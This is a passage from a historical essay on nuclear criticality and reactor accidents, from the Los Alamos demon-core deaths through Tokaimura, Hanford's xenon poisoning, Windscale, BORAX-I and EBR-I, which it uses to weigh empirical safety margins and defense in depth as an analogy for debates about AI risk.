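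The defense is weaker for the two deaths. Japan had announced its surrender about a week before Daghlian's accident, and Slotin was giving a demonstration more than eight months after the war ended. Both men may have been following habits formed in wartime, but neither was racing to end the war. It also mattered little that nobody could calculate the critical point, because the counters measured the real assembly whatever its shape. Daghlian had located the critical point to within one brick out of more than fifty, which let him work so close to it that he had no room for a slip.

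The best explanation is that neither experiment had a mechanical safety margin. In Chicago, weights pulled the safety rods into the pile if the current failed. In some of the hydride experiments, a pneumatic lift raised the lower half of the assembly into the upper half, so gravity tended to separate them. The machine also shut itself down if the neutron count passed a set limit. Around the demon core, gravity pulled the reflector toward the plutonium, and only the experimenter's hand or a screwdriver held it back. A shell falls one centimeter in about a twentieth of a second, which is less time than a person needs to react. Once a ball of plutonium is past prompt critical, its power can double many times in a thousandth of a second. The burst ends when the heat expands the metal and lowers its density. By reacting quickly, Slotin could cut short the weaker chain reaction that followed the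 burst, but he could not prevent the burst itself.

The laboratory already had ideas for a safer arrangement. In July 1945, the month before Daghlian's accident, Frisch described a more powerful successor to Dragon in notes that Malenfant transcribed. Compressed air would hold two movable plugs in place against strong springs, so that the springs would pull the reactor apart if anyone released the pressure or a safety circuit tripped. A timer would trigger the same separation if the slug arrived late. A mechanical stop would prevent the crew from changing k by more than a small amount between drops. Frisch also suggested running the machine for months with a dummy slug to look for wear.

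Frisch believed these measures could make an explosion "humanly impossible". He still considered what would happen if the slug stuck in the center, and wrote that the explosion would destroy the laboratory but people a mile away would be safe. The notes turned up decades later with a notebook Slotin had signed, and they credit one idea to "LS". Slotin had therefore probably discussed the machine with Frisch, although this doesn't prove he knew about the safety measures.

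The accidents are uncomfortable for both sides of the AI dispute. Daghlian and Slotin had a sound theory and working instruments, but these didn't save them because they had arranged the experiment so that a warning could come too late to use. They knew the theory and still worked by hand. Someone who puts theory first could fairly answer that the theory was a reason not to work this way, since it implied that no hand could move fast enough.

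### The rules after Slotin's death

Hand assembly continued after Daghlian's death. Paxton (1978) recounts in *Thirty Years at Pajarito Canyon Site* that the laboratory moved its critical experiments to a more remote canyon in April 1946, but that people there still assembled urgent ones by hand. After Slotin's accident, the laboratory banned the practice and rushed to complete a new building, which opened in 1947. Its control room was a quarter of a mile away, and nobody could come closer than that while an assembly was running.

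Hutchinson and colleagues list the main rules that came with the new site. Operators had to run every experiment remotely unless it could become critical only through several independent, improbable accidents at once. This test later became standard in plants that process nuclear material. Operators also had to follow written procedures, monitor the neutrons, and bring the parts together slowly enough for a person to respond. They had to predict the critical point from subcritical measurements before reaching it. Each assembly needed two independent safety devices, either of which could stop the reaction by separating the parts.

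Most of these precautions had been used before. Fermi's group had predicted the critical point from subcritical readings in 1942 and had given their pile several means of shutdown. Dragon's crew had followed a fixed set of checks before each drop. The new rules made these precautions compulsory, and the quarter-mile distance protected people even when the others failed.

In February 1951, operators were testing how close two large pieces of enriched uranium could come under water before they went critical. When they shut the experiment down, the device that lifted one piece out of the water swung it toward the other, and the assembly went past prompt critical. The burst produced about 10¹⁷ fissions, ten times as many as Daghlian's, but nobody received any radiation. In April 1952, two people independently miscalculated how many uranium plates they could safely stack, and the crew tried to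 assemble eleven. A plot of the inverse multiplication against the number of plates shows that eleven was too many. That burst was 50% larger than Daghlian's.

Hutchinson and colleagues count only one fatal accident in an American critical experiment since the rules came in. The laboratory also returned to the kind of work Dragon had begun. From 1953, operators used Lady Godiva to produce about a thousand deliberate bursts past prompt critical, each of which ended when the uranium heated and expanded. Two bursts overshot the safe limit. The second, in February 1957, produced 1.2 × 10¹⁷ fissions and warped the uranium beyond reuse, while the operators were a quarter of a mile away.

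## What did sixty criticality accidents change in practice?

After Slotin's death, Los Alamos protected its experimenters by moving them a quarter of a mile from the assemblies. Factories that purify uranium and plutonium can't easily do the same. Their workers stand within arm's reach of the material and usually aren't experts in chain reactions, so a plant is safe only if nothing in it comes near the critical point. McLaughlin and colleagues reviewed sixty accidents up to the end of 1999, leaving out those in large power reactors. Twenty-two of the sixty happened in such plants and 38 in critical experiments or research reactors.

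### The record

Counting the accidents by decade gives this table. One experiment dated only to "the late 1940s or early 1950s" is under the 1950s.

| Decade | Process plants | Experiments and research reactors |
|---|---|---|
| 1940s | 0 | 5 |
| 1950s | 6 | 16 |
| 1960s | 11 | 13 |
| 1970s | 3 | 2 |
| 1980s | 0 | 1 |
| 1990s | 2 | 1 |

The plant accidents killed nine people, and the others killed twelve, including Daghlian and Slotin. *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (American Nuclear Society NCSD Education Committee, 2020) dates the last reported accident anywhere to 1999 and the last in the United States to 1978.

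Of the 22 plant accidents, 21 involved solutions or slurries and one involved metal ingots. None happened in storage or transport. Water slows neutrons, so a solution needs much less uranium or plutonium to go critical than solid metal does. Liquids also leak and collect in unexpected places.

McLaughlin and colleagues found that every plant accident had several causes. Equipment failure was at most a minor one, and no accident came from a specialist's faulty calculation. They also found no new physics, and somebody in the field already knew enough to predict each accident, but that person usually wasn't present.

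### What the workers at Oak Ridge hadn't heard

Physicists had noticed this problem during the war. The Army kept most workers at the Oak Ridge plants in Tennessee from knowing that the uranium-235 they were separating was for a bomb. Richard Feynman told the story in a 1975 lecture, *Los Alamos from Below*. The physicist Emilio Segrè had gone to Oak Ridge to help with measurements and saw men wheeling around a tank of uranium nitrate solution. He asked whether they would handle the purified uranium the same way, and they saw no reason not to. The Army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and had concluded that the plant would never have that much in one place. Its officers didn't know that slow neutrons could sustain a reaction in a far smaller amount dissolved in water.

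Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, asked Segrè to note where material would collect in the plant. Meanwhile, two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much could safely come together, Robert Christy's for solutions and Feynman's for dry powders. Feynman then went to Oak Ridge to explain the results, which meant telling people there things the Army wanted to keep secret. On Oppenheimer's advice, he said that Los Alamos couldn't accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the people there knew how it worked. A colonel agreed after a few minutes' thought. Feynman explained neutrons to the engineers, who set up small groups to do their own calculations and began to redesign the plant.

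Feynman was telling the story thirty years later, so he may have embellished the dialogue. He exaggerated slightly when he said that a reaction in water needs a hundredth as much uranium. A bare metal ball needs about 46 kilograms of uranium-235, and a solution surrounded by water needs about 0.8, which is closer to a sixtieth. But the danger was real. In June 1958 a chain reaction started in a 208-liter drum at Oak Ridge's Y-12 plant. McLaughlin and colleagues estimate that the drum contained only 2.1 kilograms of uranium-235 in solution.

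The first recorded plant accident happened in March 1953 at Mayak, a Soviet plutonium works. Mayak limited each vessel to 500 grams of plutonium, but it didn't train its operators in criticality safety, and they were ignoring the limit. Two of them set out to combine the contents of two vessels, 624 grams in all, in a third that the log listed as empty. The third vessel already held some solution, which brought the total to 842 grams. The liquid foamed and grew hot. The operators had no alarm to warn them that this was a chain reaction, and they pumped the liquid back into one of the original vessels. Some of the solution had escaped into a vacuum trap, which is probably the only reason the reaction didn't restart.

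### Vessels too narrow to become critical

The safest limits are built into the equipment, so nobody has to remember them. In a long, narrow pipe, every neutron is close to a wall, and adding solution only makes the column longer. The share of neutrons that leak out through the sides hardly changes, so below a certain width the pipe stays subcritical however much solution it contains. For highly enriched uranium in water, the American standard ANSI/ANS-8.1 sets that width at just under 14 centimeters, even if water surrounds the pipe. Engineers call this safe or favorable geometry. The person who fills the pipe doesn't need to understand neutrons, because the people who calculated its width did.

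If a plant needs wider vessels, it can limit the mass instead. The same standard gives a limit of about 0.76 kilograms of uranium-235 for a solution of any shape. Plants often set their own limit at less than half the critical mass, so that a worker who adds the same batch twice doesn't cause an accident. A mass limit is weaker protection than a narrow pipe because it depends on someone measuring and recording every batch correctly.

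Soviet plants provide some of the best evidence that the vessels mattered. Before their first accident, nearly all their vessels were wide enough to become critical, because bigger vessels meant more production. By 1968 the plants had replaced more than 95% of these vessels. Eleven of the 13 Soviet and Russian plant accidents had happened by the end of that year. The other two were in 1978, with metal ingots, and in 1997, in Novosibirsk. A fall in production can't explain the change, since the Soviet Union went on making bomb material into the late 1980s. Better vessels may not be the only cause, though. McLaughlin and colleagues also point to the criticality specialists whom plants hired, the written standards those specialists drew up, and closer attention from senior managers.

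Safe geometry also depends on the vessel keeping its designed shape. The Novosibirsk plant collected waste liquid from making fuel rods in two tall, flat tanks, each supposed to be 10 centimeters thick. The designers calculated that the pair could not become critical with less than 100 kilograms of uranium-235. Over the years the tanks bulged, to as much as 13.2 centimeters in places, and a uranium crust built up inside them where they were thickest. Nobody was checking for either problem. The tanks were approved for uranium enriched to 36%, but the plant had switched to uranium enriched to 90%. On May 15, 1997, the tanks became critical with about 17 kilograms of uranium-235 in them. Workers pumped in a boron solution to absorb neutrons, but the reaction restarted five times over the next day, until they circulated a concentrated lithium solution through the tanks.

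### Double contingency and the Tokaimura accident

Since any one protection can fail, plants adopted the test that Los Alamos had set for working without remote control. Under this test, now called the double contingency principle, an accident should require at least two unlikely, independent changes in conditions at the same time. If a pipe bursts, for example, the solution should spread into a layer too shallow to become critical. Independence matters most, because two protections are little better than one if the same mistake defeats both.

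That happened at Tokaimura, Japan, in 1999. A company called JCO was preparing a solution of uranium enriched to 18.8% for an experimental reactor. Its workers usually handled uranium enriched to 3 to 5%. Under the company's license, they had to dissolve no more than 2.4 kilograms of uranium at a time and store the solution in columns of safe geometry. But the drain under the columns was only about 10 centimeters above the floor, so the product bottles were awkward to fill. A precipitation tank in the same building was easier to drain and had a stirrer, but it was 45 centimeters wide, too wide to be a safe geometry.

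On September 29 three workers poured four batches into the tank. They added two more the next morning and had almost finished pouring the seventh when the chain reaction began. The tank then held about 45 liters of solution containing 3.1 kilograms of uranium-235, compared with 0.45 kilograms in a single batch. Its shape was nearly ideal for a chain reaction. McLaughlin and colleagues estimate that a cylinder of those proportions needs only about 1.1 times as much uranium as a sphere to sustain one.

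The reaction lasted about 20 hours, partly because water in the tank's cooling jacket reflected neutrons back into the solution. Teams took turns opening the pipes outside the building, and they stopped the reaction by forcing the water out with argon gas. Two of the three workers died, one after 82 days and the other after 210.

The workers defeated both protections by choosing the tank. It lacked the safe geometry, and combining seven batches in it made the limit on each batch ineffective. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2000) concluded that the double contingency protection had been "compromised and lost". It also judged that the accident would probably not have happened if the workers had known that a shortcut could start a chain reaction. Two of them had never run the process before, and the third had only a few months' experience.

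Their ignorance came partly from a confident safety review. Japan's regulator had accepted that there was "no possibility" of a criticality accident from malfunctions or other failures. JCO therefore had no criticality alarm and no specific training on the hazard, and the regulator hadn't inspected the plant since 1992. The company had been changing its procedures for years without telling the regulator. France's atomic energy commission, CEA, dates the first change to 1993, when workers began dissolving uranium in buckets instead of the proper vessel. CEA reports that JCO's own safety group approved this, but the NRC says the production and quality divisions approved the new procedure without the safety division.

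Plants still teach the physics, even though they now rely less on workers knowing it. Idaho National Laboratory's *Criticality Safety Basics for INL FMHs and CSOs* (2012), a study guide for people who handle fissionable material, covers atoms, neutrons and chain reactions before the site's rules. Workers who know that a pipe is narrow to prevent a self-sustaining chain reaction are less likely to replace it with a wider container.

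### How much margin is enough?

When a tank isn't safe by shape alone, an analyst has to calculate its k and decide how close to 1 is acceptable. In an example with invented numbers of typical size, a computer code gives a k of 0.920 for a tank of uranium solution. The code simulates a limited number of neutrons as they scatter, cause fissions and escape, so its result has a statistical error of 0.001. The analyst adds twice that error, which brings k to 0.922.

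The analyst then tests the code on benchmarks, which are well-documented laboratory experiments with similar materials. Suppose each of these assemblies was exactly critical, so the right answer is always 1. If the code gives 0.994 on average, it has a bias of −0.006. This is an error in the dangerous direction. The results also vary from one benchmark to another, and the experimenters didn't know their own dimensions and materials perfectly, so the analyst allows another 0.009 for uncertainty in the bias. Finally, the analyst subtracts an added margin, commonly 0.05:

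limit = 1 − 0.006 − 0.009 − 0.050 = 0.935

The tank passes, since 0.922 is below 0.935.

| Part of the calculation | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Critical point | 1.000 | Theory |
| Calculated k of the tank, with statistical error | 0.922 | Theory, using measured cross sections |
| Bias | −0.006 | Comparison with experiments |
| Uncertainty in the bias | −0.009 | Statistics from the same comparison |
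| Added margin | −0.050 | Judgment |

The margin of subcriticality, which is how far an analyst keeps a system from the critical point, is mostly empirical here. More than three quarters of the gap between the limit on k, 0.935, and the critical value, 1, allows for errors that nobody has identified. For a bare ball of uranium metal, in which a 10% change in mass changes k by about 3%, this limit would allow about 37 of the 46 kilograms needed for a chain reaction.

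The analyst still needs theory to choose the benchmarks. A code that is accurate for uranium in water may be less accurate for plutonium in oil, and the analyst has to know which differences matter. If no similar experiments exist, the analyst needs a larger margin or a new experiment. The margin also does not help much if the calculation describes the wrong object, as it did at Novosibirsk.

### A wrong digit at Sarov

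The benchmarks come from people who assemble fissile material in laboratories, and one of them died while rebuilding an old experiment, probably to check it for use as a benchmark. Alexander Zakharov worked at the Russian nuclear weapons center in Sarov, formerly called Arzamas-16. He had carried out several hundred criticality experiments, according to the IAEA's *The Criticality Accident in Sarov* (2001). On June 17, 1997, he was rebuilding a 1972 assembly, a ball of enriched uranium inside a copper reflector. He was working alone, against the rules, and hadn't completed the required paperwork.

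Zakharov had taken the dimensions from the original logbook, but he wrote down the copper's outside diameter as 265 millimeters instead of 205. This made the reflector 49 millimeters thick instead of 19, with about three and a half times as much copper. He built the lower half on a movable table, using the largest copper shells he could find, which were slightly smaller than his notes called for. As he was putting the first upper shell in place, it slipped from his gloved hand and fell onto the uranium, and the assembly went past prompt critical.

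The machine had an automatic shutdown, which dropped the table to separate the lower half of an assembly from the upper half. It worked, but the fallen shell was resting on the lower half and went down with it. Zakharov walked out, closed the doors and told his colleagues what had happened. He died less than three days later. The reaction continued for more than six days, until a crew lifted most of the assembly away by remote control.

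Klein (1998), in *Evaluation of the 17 June 1997 Criticality Accident at Arzamas-16*, found strong circumstantial evidence that Zakharov was preparing data for an international handbook of benchmarks. In May his group had sent Los Alamos a list of proposed experiments, and on June 11 Los Alamos chose seven of them. One was a uranium ball with a copper reflector whose outside diameter was given as 265 millimeters. That diameter was wrong, and it had passed through two laboratories of experts before Zakharov used it.

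Klein relied partly on press reports, and some of his details are wrong or at least disputed. For example, he thought Zakharov had left out the neutron source, while McLaughlin and colleagues, who worked with Russian specialists, place one at the center of the core. With a source and a working counter, Zakharov could have measured the multiplication after adding each shell and probably would have seen that he was much closer to critical than he expected. But he thought he was repeating an experiment that had already been done safely. After the accident, Klein calculated that the assembly in Zakharov's notes would have had a k of about 1.1 when closed. If anyone had done that calculation beforehand, as plants do for an ordinary tank, they would have caught the wrong digit before Zakharov began the assembly.

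## What did the designers of the first large reactors fail to predict?

Unlike Zakharov, the designers of the first large reactors faced effects that nobody had measured, some of them far too weak to notice in a small pile. Chicago Pile-1 had run at no more than about 200 watts. Less than two years later, the Americans started a reactor at Hanford designed for more than a million times that power, as Voices of the Manhattan Project's *B Reactor* points out.

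### The reactor that stopped by itself

The chemical company DuPont built B Reactor to make plutonium for the bomb. The Department of Energy's *B Reactor* describes the reactor as a 1,200-ton graphite cylinder lying on its side, with 2,004 aluminum tubes running through it. The tubes held the uranium, and water flowing through them carried off the heat.

The reactor started up on September 26, 1944. Within hours its power began to fall for no reason the operators could see, and the next day the chain reaction stopped. *How B Reactor Worked And Its Mysterious Failure*, in the Los Alamos Daily Post, quotes the physicist Leona Woods Marshall's recollection: "The reactor went dead, just plain dead!" Some hours later the reactor could run again, but then its power fell as before.

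Crawford Greenewalt, DuPont's link to the physicists, plotted the readings that night. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Control Room*, he remembers getting a straight line on log-log paper and concluding that the cause had to be radioactive decay. He probably meant semi-log paper, because decay plots as a straight line on that and as a curve on log-log paper, but his conclusion was right. John Wheeler, a physicist working with DuPont, proposed that radioactive iodine was turning into xenon, which was absorbing the neutrons. Fermi confirmed this by calculation.

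About 6% of fissions lead to iodine-135, which decays into xenon-135 with a half-life of 6.6 hours. The xenon decays into cesium-135, which absorbs few neutrons, with a half-life of 9.1 hours. The xenon therefore builds up over hours as the iodine decays, and it takes hours to disappear after a shutdown.

Xenon-135 absorbs slow neutrons more strongly than any other nucleus known at the time. In an interview published by the Nuclear Museum, Dale Babcock of DuPont says the largest known cross section had been about 50,000 barns. He says xenon's was about 3.5 million, "completely unheard of, and unpredicted". The modern value is about 2.7 million barns, more than 4,000 times the cross section for fission in uranium-235.

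### Why no small pile could show it

A xenon-135 nucleus either decays or absorbs a neutron, which turns it into harmless xenon-136. It decays at a rate λ of 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ per second. It absorbs neutrons at a rate σφ, where σ is its cross section and φ is the flux, the number of neutrons crossing each square centimeter per second. Once the xenon has reached a steady level, the number of neutrons it absorbs for every 100 fissions is therefore

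6.4 × σφ / (σφ + λ)

where 6.4 is the number of xenon nuclei that 100 fissions eventually produce, nearly all of them through iodine.

At low power, σφ is tiny compared with λ, and nearly all the xenon decays before it can absorb anything. As the power rises, the fraction approaches one, and the xenon takes nearly 6.4 of the 242 neutrons from every 100 fissions. The most it can cost is therefore about 2.6% of k. Rough estimates of the flux, from each pile's power and the amount of uranium in it, give this table:

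| Pile | Power | Share of xenon that absorbs a neutron | Loss of k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Pile-1 | 200 watts | 2 in a million | 0.000006% |
| The same amount of uranium at higher power | 1,000 kilowatts | 1% | 0.03% |
| B Reactor | 250,000 kilowatts | About a third | 0.9% |

In Chicago Pile-1, even a run of several days would have changed k by only as much as moving the control strip a tenth of a millimeter, which was less than the effect of the weather. The second row roughly describes the X-10 reactor at Oak Ridge, which was the pilot plant for Hanford and had an initial design power of 1,000 kilowatts. A loss of 0.03% was measurable, but someone would have had to separate it from the effects of temperature and know that this was worth doing.

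The Hanford designers knew the relevant physical law, and Wheeler had warned that fission products might absorb neutrons, but they didn't know the constant for how strongly xenon absorbs them. Fermi had successfully determined k by measuring whole assemblies. That method couldn't supply the constant for xenon, because the xenon wasn't there to measure until the reactor had run for hours at high power.

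### Who ordered the extra tubes?

Bankoff (2004), in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up*, recalls that calculations based on measurements at almost zero power called for at least 1,500 fueled channels. DuPont had installed 2,004. As the crew loaded more of them, the reactor's power still fell, but more slowly, and it finally held steady with about 1,950 in use. The added channels widened the fueled part of the pile, so a smaller share of the neutrons leaked out. The extra fuel provided enough spare k to make up for the neutrons the xenon absorbed. Atomic Archive's explanation, that the larger pile could reach a power high enough to overwhelm the xenon, is misleading because xenon absorbs more neutrons at higher power.

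Accounts differ about why the channels were there. Bankoff, who took part in the work, says that Hood Worthington, the head of DuPont's design team, added a third to the required capacity because chemical engineers normally did. The Los Alamos Daily Post credits another DuPont engineer, George Graves, and connects his insistence on extra room with Wheeler's warning about poisons, which are materials that absorb neutrons in a reactor. In a third version, which the Hanford veteran Roger Rohrbacher told the Atomic Heritage Foundation and introduced as "the story", Greenewalt took Fermi's figure of 1,500 to General Groves.

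The size of the margin supports Bankoff. A third more than 1,500 channels is 2,000, almost exactly what DuPont built, and nobody could have worked out that number from the poison. If xenon-135 had had a cross section of 50,000 barns, the largest then known, it would have reduced k by only about 0.03% at full power. A stable poison of that strength could have reduced k further, but over weeks or months, not overnight. Wheeler's warning may well still have helped DuPont defend the extra channels against the scientists who, according to Atomic Archive, complained of the company's "excessive caution".

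That makes B Reactor a good case for empirical margins, although its margin was big enough partly by luck. If Bankoff's figure is right, the reactor needed about 450 of its roughly 500 spare channels. He thought a slightly stronger effect would have left it inoperable behind its ten-foot shielding.

The engineers could also recover from this mistake, because xenon stops a reactor instead of making it run away. They could watch the failure, find its cause overnight and try again. The mistake delayed them, and they discharged the first irradiated slugs on Christmas Day.

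### Energy stored in graphite

Another effect took years to become serious. Wigner foresaw during the war that fast neutrons would knock carbon atoms out of place in graphite crystals, and that this might change the graphite's shape and strength. Szilard pointed out that the displaced atoms would store energy and might release it suddenly as heat. Both were right, and the graphite at Hanford swelled.

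Displaced atoms can move back when the graphite gets warm enough, and they release heat when they do. If a one-degree rise releases more heat than it takes to warm the graphite by one degree, the graphite keeps heating itself. No early test could have shown this, because the damage depends on the total number of fast neutrons that have passed through the graphite. At full power, B Reactor produced as many fast neutrons in two thousandths of a second as Chicago Pile-1 did in its 45-minute run at 200 watts.

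Britain built two graphite reactors at Windscale, on the northwest coast of England, to make plutonium. According to Damn Interesting's *The Windscale Disaster*, the builders didn't understand that the graphite would store energy. Szilard had already raised the possibility, but this knowledge had apparently not reached them in a usable form, perhaps because American law had cut off most exchange of nuclear information with Britain in 1946. After about two years of operation, the cores unexpectedly heated up, once while the reactor was shut down.

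The operators responded by heating the graphite from time to time, so that it would release its stored energy before too much built up. They called this a Wigner release, and it became routine.

EBSCO's *England's Windscale Reactor Releases Radiation* gives the timetable of the last one. The operators shut down Pile No. 1 early on October 7, 1957, and let it cool. That evening they turned off the blowers that cooled it and restarted it at low power to warm the graphite. By the next morning some thermocouples (electric thermometers) showed the core cooling again, as if the release had died out early. At 11:05 they heated it a second time, and the power went higher than it should have.

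The American Nuclear Society's *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (2025) describes the release as a response to unusual heating in the core. EBSCO's version is more likely, because the operators had shut the pile down and checked the thermocouples first. The readings were misleading because some thermocouples were not in the hottest parts of the core, as Wikipedia's *Windscale fire* notes, so parts of the graphite could be much hotter than anyone in the control room knew. Temperatures kept rising through October 9 and 10, according to the official report quoted in Hansard (1986), and on the 10th the operators discovered a fire.

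The second heating is one of the most likely causes of the fire, but nobody has established the exact cause. The official inquiry thought that a can of uranium had burst and caught fire, while a later report proposed that something else failed first. The energy stored in the graphite therefore contributed to the fire but may not have started it. The inquiry's *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile* says that the pile released significant amounts of radioactive material on October 10 and 11.

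Filters at the top of the chimneys kept the release from being much worse. John Cockcroft, a senior British physicist, had recommended them in case uranium at the back of the reactor caught fire, which was close to what happened. The builders ignored him until late in construction, so they had to fit the filters to the tops of finished chimneys, and engineers mocked them as "Cockcroft's follies". Like DuPont's extra tubes, the filters looked excessive to people who trusted the design, though Cockcroft had a particular accident in mind.

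Empirical methods worked less well at Windscale than at Hanford. By 1957 everyone involved knew that the graphite stored energy, but they lacked a good theory of how much remained in each part of the core and what would trigger its release. They relied instead on a procedure that had worked before. But the core had too few instruments in the right places, and its graphite changed with every month of operation. The government set up a committee to review the factors in a controlled release only after the fire, and it reported in July 1958.

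### BORAX-I: an explosion larger than planned

American engineers also set out to find surprises. In the early 1950s, most of them expected steam bubbles to make a water-cooled reactor behave erratically. Samuel Untermyer, a scientist at Argonne National Laboratory, thought the bubbles would shut it down. In a reactor where water is the moderator, steam pushes water out of the core, so fewer neutrons slow down and k falls. To test this, he and Walter Zinn, by then Argonne's director, built a small reactor called BORAX-I in the Idaho desert in 1953.

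Dietrich explains the method in *Experimental Investigation of the Self-Limitation of Power During Reactivity Transients*. The crew brought the reactor to critical at about one watt, then used springs to shoot a control rod out of the core. The power rose exponentially until the water boiled and the reaction died down. They raised k a little further each time, but only as far as the earlier results suggested was safe. Over fourteen months they ran more than two hundred experiments, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Imagining the Worst* (2024), and the fuel never melted. In the more violent ones, hot water shot high into the air, and tourists on the highway thought they had seen a geyser.

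For the last experiment, on July 22, 1954, they chose conditions that should just begin to melt the fuel. The water would start below boiling point, as in most water-cooled reactors, which meant that the power would rise further before steam could stop it. The data from similar tests in 1953 were, Dietrich admits, "very meager". These were the forecast and the result:

| | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
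| Reactor period (milliseconds) | 2.0 to 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Energy released (megawatt-seconds) | 80 | About 135 |
| Fuel plates melted | About 4% | Most of them |

The explosion tore the reactor tank apart, threw pieces of fuel 200 to 300 feet, and carried away everything above the core. Zinn shouted to the operator, Harold Lichtenberger, to put the rods back in, and Lichtenberger answered that one was flying through the air. A dent in a pressure gauge found in the debris indicated a pressure of at least 6,000 pounds per square inch.

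The crew underestimated how much energy the reactor would release before it shut itself down. They had not pushed k further than they intended, since the power rose slightly more slowly than predicted. Dietrich attributes the error to the uncertainty of extrapolating, and notes that the milder experiments of 1954 would have given a better estimate. But the reactor released about 70% more energy than predicted, which raised the share of melted plates from 4% to more than half. When fuel melts into water, steam can form explosively, and the earlier trials had not prepared anyone for how violent that would be. Dietrich couldn't say whether a simple steam explosion explained all of the damage.

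Untermyer's theory was right about every test before the last one but incomplete beyond that range. The last test revealed the gap by adding more reactivity to the same small reactor, so a larger reactor was not needed. *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970* lists the test as an accident and gives the cause as "Estimate of expected excursion too low", although the crew had meant to destroy the reactor.

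Nobody received a significant dose of radiation, because the precautions didn't depend on the prediction being right. The crew ran the reactor from a trailer half a mile away. They had delayed the test by a day because the wind was blowing the wrong way, and evacuation buses stood by with their engines warm. Zinn had told the Atomic Energy Commission that the worst outcome he could imagine was having to close the site for some weeks. Later experimenters in Idaho returned to study the untested range between mild damage and destruction, and as part of that work they deliberately destroyed another reactor, SPERT-I, in November 1962.

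### EBR-I: an instability nobody could explain

Experimental Breeder Reactor No. 1, or EBR-I, stood about half a mile from BORAX-I. Its enriched uranium core was the size of a football, had no moderator, and used a liquid alloy of sodium and potassium as coolant. The reactor ran smoothly at full power and normal flow. But when the operators reduced the coolant flow, the power first rose and only later fell. At certain flows and frequencies, the power could also oscillate.

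A reactor whose power rises when it heats up is dangerous, because the extra power heats it further. Over longer periods EBR-I seemed safe, since the operators had to add reactivity (raise k) to hold it at a higher power. *Instability Studies with EBR-I, Mark III* explains that this long-term behavior was the sum of two effects. When the fuel warmed up, a prompt effect raised k almost at once, and a delayed effect later lowered it by more. The physical origin of both effects was "not at all understood". *The EBR-I Meltdown* adds that the prompt effect had grown after Argonne installed a second core in 1954.

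On November 29, 1955, the experimenters stopped the main flow of coolant and let the power rise to measure the effect. Zinn wanted the fuel to reach 500 degrees Celsius. The automatic safety devices would have shut the reactor down before that, so he had them disconnected. He told the Atomic Energy Commission that a badly timed shutdown could melt the core. The experimenters planned to stop the reaction by hand when the power reached 1,500 kilowatts or began doubling every second.

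When it was time to shut down the reactor, an assistant misunderstood the operator and used a slow control rod instead of the fast one. The operator then pushed the right button, but the mistake had delayed the shutdown by two seconds. Later calculations put the peak power at about 9,000 kilowatts. Between 40% and 50% of the core melted. There was no explosion, and the crew learned of the damage from a radiation alarm fifteen minutes later.

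Explaining the instability took years of further work. Each fuel rod was hotter on the side facing the middle of the core, so that side expanded more and the rod bent inward. This brought the uranium closer together, which raised k immediately. The delayed effect probably came from a thick steel plate above the core. When hot coolant reached the plate, the plate expanded and carried the tops of the rods outward, which lowered k again. With the main flow stopped, the plate's effect almost vanished, leaving little to offset the rise in k from the bending.

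Smith and colleagues tested the explanation in 1957 with a new core, in which three thin zirconium ribs on each rod held it in place. The instability disappeared. When they cut ribs off some of the rods, the inward bending came back. But Lellouche (1975), in *The EBR-I Incident*, found that the records of the accident itself fit much better if the coolant was also raising k in the last stages.

The experimenters at EBR-I didn't know about a simple mechanical process that could occur even in a very small reactor. They had seen its symptoms under modest changes in flow and were running the test because of them, which shows that measurement was useful. But they had no theory to tell them how quickly the power would rise, and they had removed the protection that didn't require one. Instead they relied on two people understanding each other within a second or two, which was a poor substitute.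 The harm stayed small because the core was small and the site was remote. The designers had also foreseen that damaged fuel might jam, and had made it possible to lift the whole core out in one piece.

### Castle Bravo

The hydrogen bomb test that Yudkowsky and Soares cite took place at Bikini Atoll on March 1, 1954, a few months before the end of BORAX-I. The bomb's designers expected an explosion equal to about 5 million tons of TNT and got 15 million. The extra energy came from lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in the bomb and which they had assumed was inert. A fast enough neutron breaks lithium-7 into helium, another neutron and tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers had counted on tritium only from lithium-6, so the reaction produced far more fuel than they expected.

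Only distance limited the harm, and it wasn't enough to keep fallout from reaching inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat about 85 nautical miles away. One of the boat's crew died that year. Nobody can correct for a bad forecast during a bomb's explosion, as the crew at Hanford did with their reactor, because the whole reaction is over in a tiny fraction of a second.

Hanford is a better example than Castle Bravo of what can go wrong when people scale up a technology they don't fully understand, though Castle Bravo is often used as one. Xenon poisoning, the problem at Hanford, is negligible in a small pile. But a fast neutron splits a lithium-7 nucleus in the same way in a gram of lithium as in a bomb, so a laboratory could have measured the reaction with a beam of fast neutrons and a small sample if Castle Bravo's designers had thought it mattered.

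## Does defense in depth make up for missing knowledge?

DuPont's spare channels, Cockcroft's filters and half a mile of Idaho desert limited the damage from events the designers had not predicted. Reactor engineers later made this kind of protection systematic and called it defense in depth. They put several layers between the radioactive material and the public, so that each layer could still work if the ones before it failed. Wellock (2016), the NRC's historian, traces the term to the First World War, when the French and German armies began defending a deep network of connected trenches instead of a single front line.

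Defense in depth is appealing when theory is incomplete, because a layer can stop an accident that nobody foresaw. A strong building holds in the steam from a broken pipe, whatever caused the break. But its designers had to decide how strong to make it by estimating the worst accident it would face.

### Five levels and four barriers

The IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996) is the standard international description of defense in depth. In a water-cooled reactor, four barriers hold in the radioactive material: the solid fuel, the metal cladding around it, the vessel and pipes that contain the cooling water, and the containment building. Five levels of equipment and procedures protect these barriers or limit the harm if they fail.

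| Level | Purpose | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent faults | Cautious design, good construction and operation |
| 2 | Detect faults and return the plant to normal | Control and protection systems, monitoring |
| 3 | Control the accidents that the designers planned for | Safety systems such as emergency cooling, accident procedures |
| 4 | Control worse accidents and limit any release | Extra equipment, improvised measures by trained staff |
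| 5 | Reduce the harm from a release | Emergency response outside the plant |

For example, a cooling pipe might corrode. At level 1, the designers choose a resistant steel and inspectors check it. At level 2, instruments detect a small leak and the operators shut the reactor down. If the pipe breaks anyway, at level 3 emergency pumps cool the fuel. If those fail, at level 4 the staff use whatever fresh water they can find, and at level 5 the authorities shelter or evacuate people nearby.

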